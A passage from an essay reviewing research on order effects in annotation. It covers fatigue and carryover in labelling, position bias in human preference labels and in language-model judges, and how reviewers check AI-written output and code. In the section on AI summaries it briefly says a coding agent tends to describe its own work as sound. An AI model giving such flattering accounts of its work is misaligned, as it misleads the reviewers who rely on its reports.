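| Hateful | −0.00057 | −0.028, or 2.8 percentage points |
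| Offensive | −0.00090 | −0.044, or 4.4 percentage points |

The paper reports a fall of 4.5 percentage points for offensive language, which is what 50 steps would produce. The lines start at about 31% for hateful and 59% for offensive, so each rate fell by less than a tenth of its starting value. Over the whole batch, the average labeller marked 0.7 fewer tweets as hateful and 1.1 fewer as offensive than someone who kept flagging at the starting rate.

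The layout of the questions mattered more. The experiment had five versions of the task, which put both questions on one screen, on consecutive screens or in separate passes through the batch. The starting rate of "hateful" labels ranged from 28% to 35% across the versions.

### The same tweet in the same place

All fifteen people who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so the researchers can't compare early and late labels of the same tweet. Because the order was random, there is no reason to expect milder tweets at the end, but the later tweets could still be milder by chance, since only 60 different tweets appeared at each position.

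The reported standard errors (0.00015 and 0.00016) are about what you would get if all 44,550 labels were independent. But if a tweet is plainly offensive, most of its fifteen labels will be the same, and the last few add little information. If a third of the variation in labels came from differences between tweets, then with about 14.85 labels per tweet the standard errors should be larger by a factor of √(1 + 13.85/3), or about 2.4. The slope for offensive language would still be 2.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.02), but the slope for hate speech would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.11).

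Beck and colleagues found similar slopes when they controlled for the batch or for the labeller. Neither control helps with this problem, because neither accounts for which tweets came late in a batch. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order limits what they can conclude, and that the slopes might have arisen because the randomisation failed.

Comparing two versions of the task avoids the problem. In one, people marked hate speech in all fifty tweets, then went through them again marking offensive language. In the other, they marked offensive language first. By the fitted lines, people called 59% of the tweets offensive when that question came first and 54% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33% and 32%. Both versions used the same tweets, so their content can't explain the differences. However, different people did each version, and answering one question may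 change how people answer the other. Beck and colleagues did not test either difference, and the one for hate speech is small enough to be chance.

The slopes were negative for both labels in all five versions, though only five of the ten were statistically significant. The agreement between versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five used the same tweets in the same order. If milder tweets happened to come late, every version would show a decline.

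The researchers suggest that fatigue or boredom caused the decline, but labellers may also have raised their threshold after seeing what the rest of the tweets were like.

### When one label affects the next

A gradual decline does not show whether each label depends on the one before it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) looks for such carryover effects with autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value in a series is related to the previous one. Here is an invented example with nine yes-or-no items.

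| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labeller | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The labeller says yes to only one of the four items that come right after a yes (2, 4, 7 and 8), but to three of the four that come right after a no (3, 5, 6 and 9). The expert says yes to two items in each group, so the items' content doesn't explain the difference. This labeller tends to give the opposite of the previous answer, and both mistakes (items 4 and 6) fit this pattern. Nine items are far too few to rule out chance, but the same method applies to thousands.

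Mathur and colleagues fitted the model

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gₜ + noise

where Yₜ is the label a person gives to item t, Yₜ₋₁ is the label they gave to the item before, and Gₜ is the expert label. (For yes-or-no tasks, they used logistic regression.) If people judge each item only on its content, β₁ is zero. A negative β₁ means that labels move away from the previous one, and a positive β₁ means that they move towards it.

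The researchers applied this to four tasks that crowd workers had done online and found carryover in three. These are the results for the more reliable workers.

| Task | Items per batch | β₁ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 20 | −0.169 | Away from the previous label |
| Which of two events happened first? | 10 | −0.567 | Away from the previous label |
| How strong is each emotion in a headline? | 10 | −0.01 | No clear effect |
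| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 100 | +0.030 | Towards the previous score |

For the two yes-or-no tasks, e^β₁ is an odds ratio. Having just said yes lowered the odds of another yes by about 16% in the sentence task and 43% in the event task. On an item where the worker would otherwise be equally likely to give either answer, that is a gap of about 4 or 14 percentage points. (For the event task, the paper's text and table disagree about the direction of the effect when careless workers are included, so the filtered figure is safer.)

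In the headline task, workers gave six other ratings between consecutive anger ratings, which may have interrupted any carryover. One annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row, which suggests that carryover can occur on a rating scale.

In translation scoring, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by only 0.03 standard deviations. The effect shrank during the batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think it was larger at the start because workers were still learning to use the 100-point scale.

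A simpler comparison gave a larger effect. Translations that followed one scored in the top third received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed one scored in the bottom third. The top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 2.2 standard deviations apart on average, so a β₁ of 0.03 accounts for a gap of only about 0.07. The rest could be carryover that all the workers shared. The model would not capture this because it used the workers' average score in place of an expert's, and that average would contain the same bias. But these workers also saw each batch in a fixed order, so better translations may have happened to follow good ones.

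### Larger errors at the start

In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) avoided the fixed-order problem by giving each person a different random order. Participants scored 15 food reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive) and could not go back to change a score. The researchers measured error as the distance between a person's score for a review and the average score from a large group.

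Errors on the first five reviews were 19% larger than those on the last five. The order varied, so the difference can't be due to a few difficult reviews near the start. The labellers seem to have improved as they went, at least over 15 items.

Toker and colleagues also chose which reviews some groups saw first. People who began with the most positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and people who began with the most negative ones gave higher scores. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of the translation task, where scores moved towards the previous score. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. For example, Toker and colleagues started these groups with the most extreme reviews in the set, while the translations came in a random order.

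### Seven batches over ten weeks

Labelling fifteen or fifty items takes minutes, but many labelling projects last for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native Setswana speakers, as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After some training, the students labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

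Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce. With five labels, these values mean that two students gave the same label to about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

The students also became more likely to repeat the previous label. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured the average length of runs, which are unbroken sequences of the same label. For example, neutral, neutral, positive, neutral contains three runs with an average length of 1.33. The average rose from 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, steadily for two of the students and less consistently for the third. The researchers interpret this as "autopilot", meaning that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet.

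Some runs occur by chance. If labels come in random order, the average run length is 1/(1 − s), where s is the probability that two labels in a row match. In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so s is 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43², or about 0.38, and the average run is about 1.6. The students' runs were a little shorter than this at first and a little longer at the end. If a late batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, random order would give an average of about 1.9. Without knowing the mix in each batch, we can't tell whether the students were labelling automatically or had more neutral tweets to label.

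The fall in agreement may instead be due to the students labelling the same tweet further apart in time in later batches. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets where their labels were more than a day apart. In the early batches they mostly labelled each tweet at about the same time, but in the last batch their labels for the same tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a context and have similar energy levels. That seems a weak explanation for near-perfect agreement on tweets that are often ambiguous. According to the paper, the students worked independently. But if they discussed any hard cases while labelling at the same time, early agreement would have been artificially high, and part of the later fall would be a return to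 the level they reach independently.

The study's thousands of labels describe its three students well, but three people are too few to support a general claim about labellers, and the study gives little evidence of how much other people would vary. The students also attended the same university on the same calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester, so the students may all have been distracted for the same reason.

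Larger groups don't show the same decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the accuracy of long-term crowd workers fell by an average of only 1.5% over their whole time on a task, a drop that could be due to chance. But crowd workers can stop when they get tired, whereas the students had to finish a fixed set of tweets.

### Labelling the same item twice

A more direct way to look for drift is to show people an item again later without telling them. The content is the same both times, so any systematic change must come from the labeller. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches and in their own random order. In each batch,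 40 of the early items came up again later.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items that kept their label | 61 of 80 (76%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |

Many labels changed, but the changes went in both directions, as we would expect from ordinary inconsistency. Drift would cause more changes in one direction than the other. The number of "annoying" labels fell by one for the first annotator and rose by two for the second.

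The share of all items that each annotator called annoying also stayed roughly flat within each batch. Between batches, the second annotator's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. The annotator labelled the batches on different days, so the rise could be due to the day, the break or what the annotator had learned in between.

This is some evidence against strong drift within a batch, but the check could easily have missed modest drift. With seven changes into or out of "annoying", the first annotator's net change has a margin of error of about five items in 80, or six percentage points, which is more than the decline in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The study also has even fewer annotators than the Setswana study, and both annotators were its authors, who expected the newer papers to annoy them more.

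The annotators' own impressions were a poor guide to how their rates changed. The first annotator reported finding the phrase more and more annoying but had no net rise in their overall rate. The second annotator's rate went up.

### Accuracy or frequency?

Whether any of these results concern accuracy depends on what the researchers compared the labels with.

| Result | Compared with | What it can show |
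|---|---|---|
| Fewer hateful and offensive labels late in a batch | Nothing | How often people use the label |
| Carryover in the sentence and event tasks | Expert labels | Mistakes |
| Carryover in translation scores | Other workers' average | Departures from the group, but not biases the group shares |
| Larger errors on early reviews | Average of a large group | Accuracy, if the average opinion is the right answer |
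| Falling agreement in Setswana | The other two students | A minimum rate of mistakes |
| Longer runs in Setswana | Nothing | How often people repeat a label |
| Hidden repeats | The same person's earlier label | Consistency |

The Setswana disagreement figures give a minimum error rate because, if a tweet has only one correct label, at least one of two students who disagree must be wrong. Students disagreed on 6% of tweets in the first batch and 32% in the last, so at least 3% of the labels in the first batch and 16% in the last were wrong. The true rates could be higher, since students can also agree on a wrong label.

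For hateful and offensive language, it may not be clear what counts as a mistake. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) distinguishes tasks that have a true label from subjective ones, where disagreement can reflect real differences in how people see the same text. If a labeller calls a tweet offensive when it comes second in a batch but would not have done so had it come fiftieth, the order affected the label, but we still don't know which label to keep.

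The results on accuracy suggest that labels improve early in a batch. Errors shrank over 15 reviews, and carryover shrank over 100 translations. Neither result rules out a decline later in a long session.

Most of these data concern text written by people, such as tweets, headlines and customer reviews. The translations came from 2013 systems, which were much cruder than current models. Zamaraeva and colleagues also labelled a separate set of about 400 sentences, nearly half of them from papers written by GPT models. Each annotator gave the same label to 80% of the hidden repeats in that set, close to the figures for the main set. But those repeats included both human and AI writing, so they don't show whether people drift more or less when they label AI-written text.

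Existing datasets often can't settle the question either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the data available for training reward models usually don't record how long each labeller had been working or when they took breaks.

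## Does it matter which of two responses is shown first?

People who compare two AI responses seem to lean only slightly towards one position, and not always the same one. Most of the evidence comes from preference labels that companies collected to train reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each of about 9,000 pairs of responses. They couldn't choose a tie, but some pairs ended up tied because the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. Response 2 won in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%.

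With this many pairs, a gap of 5.1 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it (3.7 points) came from pairs where the winner was only "slightly better". We would expect this from a position effect, since a small bias is most likely to change the choice when the responses are close in quality.

Position may not be the cause, however. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A modest imbalance would be enough to produce the result. If the stronger model's response won 70% of the time in either position and came second in 58% of pairs, the second response would win about 53% of the time, which is its share in these data excluding ties.

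The annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher score in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for Response 1. The second responses may have been better, but a position effect could also have influenced the scores, because the same people gave them just before choosing, with both responses available.

A larger dataset shows almost no overall lean towards either Response 1 or Response 2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports judgements of 40,476 pairs on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The mean was −0.003 and the standard deviation was 1.950.

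| Subset | Pairs | Mean preference | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |

The overall mean is so close to zero partly because the code subset leaned towards the first response and the others leaned slightly towards the second. The code subset's lean is small but very unlikely to be chance, since its mean of −0.128 is more than six standard errors from zero. If every preference had a strength of 2, that mean would correspond to the first response winning about 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe the bias as low because each mean is small compared with the standard deviation, but that comparison only shows that individual judgements vary widely.

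The same caveat applies here, because 17 models wrote the responses and the stronger ones may have come first more often in the code subset. A mean near zero could also result from opposing biases that cancel out, with some annotators favouring the first response and others the second.

### The same pair in both orders

Showing people the same pair in both orders avoids uneven placement. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, did this with 75 crowd workers, who each judged 15 pairs in both orders, opening the first response and then the second. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the worker chose the same position both times. They report a bias rate of 20% for people and 32% for Vicuna, a small language model from 2023.

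Someone who chose at random would pick the first response in both orders 25% of the time, so the human rate of 20% does not by itself show position bias. Inconsistency alone could produce it. A worker who picks their favourite of two responses 72% of the time, wherever it appears, will pick the first position in both orders 20% of the time (0.72 × 0.28) and the second position in both orders equally often.

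A difference between those two rates would be evidence of bias, but Koo and colleagues give only one figure for people, for whichever position was worse. The workers also saw both orders within one set of 30 questions, so some may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The study therefore gives no clear sign of position bias in people, though it could easily have missed a small bias.

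### Adding position to the Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually train reward models on preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score and predicts people's choices from the difference between the scores. With a term for position, it becomes

P(second preferred) = σ(r₂ − r₁ + b)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second responses and b is the pull towards the second position. A negative b favours the first. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a term like this for language models that act as judges, and credit the idea to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

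If the two responses are equally good, their scores cancel and the probability of choosing the second is σ(b). If people choose the second of two such responses 52.5% of the time, b is ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10. The HelpSteer2 gap implies roughly this value if we split the tied pairs evenly and assume that position caused the whole gap.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always puts the new model's response second. If the models are equally good, the new one will still win 52.5% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels isn't given the order of the responses, so it will attribute the extra 0.10 in log-odds to whatever distinguishes the new model's responses, such as their length or use of bullet points. Collecting more labels in the same order would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

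Random placement solves this problem for equal responses, because each one benefits from the bias half the time. If d is a response's true advantage in score, its average chance of winning is

½σ(d + b) + ½σ(d − b)

When d is 0, this average is exactly 50% whatever the value of b. When one response is better, the bias moves its average chance of winning closer to 50%. The better response gains less from the favoured position than it loses from the other one, because it was already likely to win. This table shows how often the better response wins.

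| No position effect | b = 0.1, random placement | b = 1, when first | b = 1, when second | b = 1, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal) | 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50% |
| 60% | 59.98% | 35.6% | 80.3% | 57.9% |
| 75% | 74.95% | 52.5% | 89.1% | 70.8% |
| 90% | 89.96% | 76.8% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

When b is 0.1, random placement barely reduces the better response's measured lead. When b is 1, a response that should win 60% of the time loses nearly two thirds of its comparisons when it is shown first. With random placement, it still wins more than half of its comparisons overall, and Cai and colleagues prove that the better response does so for any finite b. But its lead over 50% shrinks by about a fifth, from 10 points to 7.9, so a team would need about 60% more labels to detect the lead with the same confidence.

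A large b also distorts the gaps between scores. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C. If b is 1 and a developer averages over both orders, the results imply gaps of 0.80 between A and B, 0.80 between B and C, and 1.67 between A and C. No three scores can match all of these exactly, because the two smaller gaps add up to 1.60. The mismatch is small here, and Cai and colleagues note that the best-fitting scores may still be close to correct.

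The model can also help check whether stronger AI models came second more often in a dataset, even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. If the second response usually wins all three match-ups, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. No ranking of the AI models could explain that, so position is the more likely cause. If there were only two AI models and one always came second, nobody could separate the effect of quality from that of position.

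### Ordinary inconsistency

People often change their minds about which response they prefer, even when nothing else changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

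| First judgement | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some of the other 32% may have involved a tie rather than a reversal, since people could also answer that the two responses were about the same. With so few judgements, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider if we allowed for differences between the ten people.

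Still, this inconsistency is large compared with a position effect of b = 0.10. Moving one of two equally good responses from first to second raises its chance of winning from 47.5% to 52.5%, which changes about five verdicts in 100. In the repeat test, about 32 in 100 changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found widespread inconsistency in two larger datasets, where the same annotators gave clearly different scores to similar items. Some of those differences may be reasonable because the items were not identical.

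A small position effect can matter more than a large amount of inconsistency, because random changes of mind cancel out as labels accumulate. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models and always shows the same one second, which shifts the win rate by 2.5 percentage points. With 100 labels, the typical chance error in the win rate is 5 points, twice the position effect. With 400 labels, the two are equal. With 10,000, the chance error is only half a point, while the position effect is still 2.5.

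### A bias that raters share

Random placement cancels a preference for one side of the screen but not for one kind of response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working under prolonged stress or reading a lot of distressing material may lead raters to favour responses that comfort and validate the user at length before offering any advice.

Their equation treats the labels as a mixture of two kinds:

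p̄ = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a particular response, δ is the change in that probability under strain, f is the share of labels from strained raters, and p̄ is the average probability over all labels.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their dog has died. One response offers only comfort, and the other offers a little comfort and then practical advice. Unstrained raters choose the comfort-only response 50% of the time, and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, that response wins 53% of the time overall. Collecting a million labels would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 53%.

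Averaging across raters doesn't remove the shift because strain pushes them in the same direction. If strain made some raters favour comfort and others favour advice, the changes could cancel out, as ordinary inconsistencies do. Raters who work separately and don't influence each other would still produce the same average if they shared that tendency.

Shared working conditions, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, cause a separate problem because they make labels correlated, and correlated labels carry less information. If judgements within a group of n raters have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 20.9, so they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change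 the average shift, but makes it harder to measure.

A reward model that fits these labels exactly would add ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, to the comforting response's score. Training another model against those scores could increase the effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the new model produces the comforting response rather than the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training may not reach this ideal. The same calculation would apply to any other bias in the labels.

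All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but have no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which are different jobs from preference rating, although the same companies sometimes employ people for both.

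The most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer validating responses as they see more distressing content. Testing it would require records of what each rater had seen, which companies generally don't publish. The proposed audit instead uses responses from publicly available models. If the hypothesis is right, models should be excessively comforting mainly when they respond to people in distress, with little change in their answers to neutral questions.

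That would be weak evidence about raters, because a company might deliberately train its model to be especially comforting to people in distress. Rater records would provide a better test. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable during sessions after researchers accounted for changes in the prompts, the models and the instructions. (As with single labels, a drift in preferences could also have other causes, such as practice or boredom.)

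### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to choose between responses, and some of these models have much stronger position biases than human reviewers appear to have. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models by asking them to choose the better of two summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

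Not all of those changes are due to position, since a model may also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allowed for this by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed anyway. By this measure, swapping the answers hardly affected five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it did affect all eight specialised models they tested, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

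The direction of the bias also varies. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose the response shown first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the one shown second for 4.2%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), three models favoured the second response: Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%.

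Wedgwood and colleagues also report that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. This figure doesn't measure position bias, because the researchers took the human choices from existing datasets and randomly decided afterwards which response to call the second. That random assignment would produce a figure near 50% regardless of where the responses appeared when people judged them.

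Even closely related models can differ in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were within 0.2 percentage points of an even split between positions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 12.5 points away. A single model's bias can also change between runs. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

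We can infer little about people from these results. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, a pattern the researchers say nobody has reported in people. The causes may also differ. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* cites evidence that language models give more weight to earlier positions because of how they process text, whereas a person can look back and forth between two responses.

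When we leave out the level pairs, GPT-5.1 chose the second response about as often as the HelpSteer2 annotators did. This similarity doesn't show that the model and the annotators share a bias, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same pairs as GPT-5.1 and chose the second response much more often.

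## Do the findings carry over when an AI did the work?

No published experiment appears to have varied the position of AI-written files in a list, or of AI-written pull requests in a queue, and counted the defects that reviewers found. Fregnan and colleagues wrote the code for their file-position experiment themselves, and Rahman and colleagues did not separate AI-written from human-written changes in their data.

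The evidence is indirect for code and for all labels except preference labels. People who give preference labels are already comparing two AI responses, and they seem to favour one position only slightly.

An AI author could change a position effect in two ways. Reviewers might read the work differently because they know an AI produced it, for example by relaxing after a few good files. The work itself might also differ in length or in the mistakes it contains. Labelling human-written code as AI-written tests only the first possibility.

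### Correcting an AI model's mistakes

The closest direct test of order comes from Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025). In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, they ran two experiments in which a total of 713 people thought they were correcting an AI model that located faces in blurred photographs. Each photograph had a box where the model had supposedly detected a face, and people had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no model, so the researchers could choose which boxes were wrong and when the errors appeared.

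In the first experiment, 359 people checked the same 40 images in a single session. Twenty-four of the boxes were correct in every group, but the groups saw the mistakes at different times.

| | Correct boxes, first 20 images | Correct boxes, last 20 images | Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | Agreement with wrong boxes, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improves | 8 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
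| Model stays the same | 12 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Model gets worse | 16 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Agreement is the share of the model's box that the person's final box covered, so someone who left a box unmoved would score 1. Half of the wrong boxes missed the face completely and the other half overlapped it by 25%, so someone who corrected them all perfectly would still score about 0.125.

People who saw most of the mistakes early agreed slightly less with the wrong boxes on hard images. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early mistakes made people less willing to rely on the model. The participants seemed unaware of it, since all three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost the same.

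Another possible explanation is that people corrected early mistakes a little better, whatever they thought of the model. When the model improved, six of the eight wrong boxes on hard images came in the first half, and when it got worse, six came in the second half. But if attention had declined steadily, the middle group should have scored halfway between the other two. Instead, it scored the same as the group whose model got worse. Each group also saw its images in one fixed order, so some of the difference may be due to the particular sequence of images.

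The accuracy of people's own boxes averaged 0.75 or 0.76 in every group, which gives no sign of late misses. People were slightly more accurate on wrong boxes when most of these boxes came late (0.70) than when they were evenly spread (0.67), perhaps because of practice, though the researchers say the difference may be noise.

The second experiment tested whether the model's accuracy in one session affected agreement in the next. In the first session, the model was right about 40%, 60% or 80% of the images, depending on the group. The 354 participants waited five seconds while the model was supposedly updated, then checked the same 40 new images, with 60% of the boxes correct. Average agreement in the second session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, with no significant difference between the groups. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has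 changed. Without a group that heard nothing about an update, we can't tell whether the announcement mattered or people just adapted quickly.

An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which Pesenti and colleagues discuss, found a larger problem. People who first saw an AI system make correct decisions came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes. But those participants chose which items to inspect and, unlike most reviewers, could not correct the system's output.

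These results are reassuring about trust that builds up during a session, but less so about code. People can see a misplaced box at a glance, and 40% of the boxes were wrong, which often reminded them to stay alert. The six-second limit also meant they could save little time by rushing the later images, and saving effort is the most likely cause of late misses in short code reviews.

### Three good or bad suggestions at the start

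A much larger experiment also found no lasting effect of early mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven, four of them wrong, were the same for everyone and came in random order.

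The quality of the first three suggestions did not meaningfully affect how people judged the other seven. The experiment found a statistically significant difference of two percentage points in accuracy between two other groups, so it would probably have detected a large effect.

Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have held beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or may have judged each suggestion on its own. Many of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Some people may also have missed the early errors, which would then be unlikely to make them more cautious.

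People missed some kinds of error far more than others.

| Error in the AI's suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that breaks the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

With so few tables, the choice of tables may explain some of this gap. Still, finding the hardest errors required understanding the rules, much as finding the corner-case bug required developers to compare the code with its documentation.

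People spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. In the file-position experiment, the first file was also on screen for longer than the last. However, everyone saw the same three tables first, while they were still learning the task. The other seven were in random order, so they would allow a fairer comparison of early and late accuracy.

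Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions and fewer correct ones than the other participants, as we would expect if they had a higher threshold for rejecting. Code reviewers have similar extra work, because they usually have to explain what is wrong. If that work deters them more late in a review, they may let doubtful code pass even though they have noticed the problem.

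### Reading an AI summary first

AI output can also influence a review when people see it before the material they are supposed to judge. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products sold on Amazon. They read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers edited the summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

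The summary changed people's attitudes more when they read it before the reviews. These figures are calculated from the fitted model and show how far a typical person's rating moved toward the summary.

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

The customer reviews moved people about equally whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. Wang and colleagues measured the change immediately after each source, so the reviews that followed may have undone some of the summary's larger initial effect.

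People often underestimated the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more.

Code reviewers may likewise read an AI-written description of a change before they read the code. A coding agent is more likely to describe its own work as sound than as faulty, and positive summaries had a smaller effect than negative ones in this experiment. That may be because people already liked the products from the sellers' descriptions, so their opinions could not improve much. A critical summary from an AI reviewer might have more influence, but it could also draw attention to some lines and away from others. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned.

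Wang and colleagues measured opinions about products, so their result applies more to a reviewer's overall impression of a change than to the chance of finding a particular bug.

### Human label or AI label

If reviewers trusted AI-written code more or less than human-written code, labelling code as AI-written should change their decisions. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 people reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labelled as human-written or AI-written, and they controlled for whether the revision was correct.

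People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no clear evidence that it mattered more for complex code than for simple code.

An "AI" label could still affect individual reviewers. In the emissions experiment, people who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions, and sceptics rejected more correct ones. If the label makes some reviewers more lenient and others stricter, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

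The result on complexity agrees with the low detection of conceptual errors in the emissions experiment, and both suggest that people miss more when something is harder to understand. Neither shows that a late position makes this worse, because complex code is just as complex when it comes first.

### How AI-written code differs

Real AI-written code may have different faults from human-written code. For example, coding agents may be prone to writing a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this fault in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project.

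The researchers used a model that converts each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. Functions that do similar things have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. Each pull request received a redundancy score:

score = max over new functions f of [ max over existing functions g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

Here v(f) and v(g) are the vectors for a new and an existing function, so the score reflects the closest match between any function the pull request adds and any function already in the project. It averaged 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's, a ratio of nearly 1.9.

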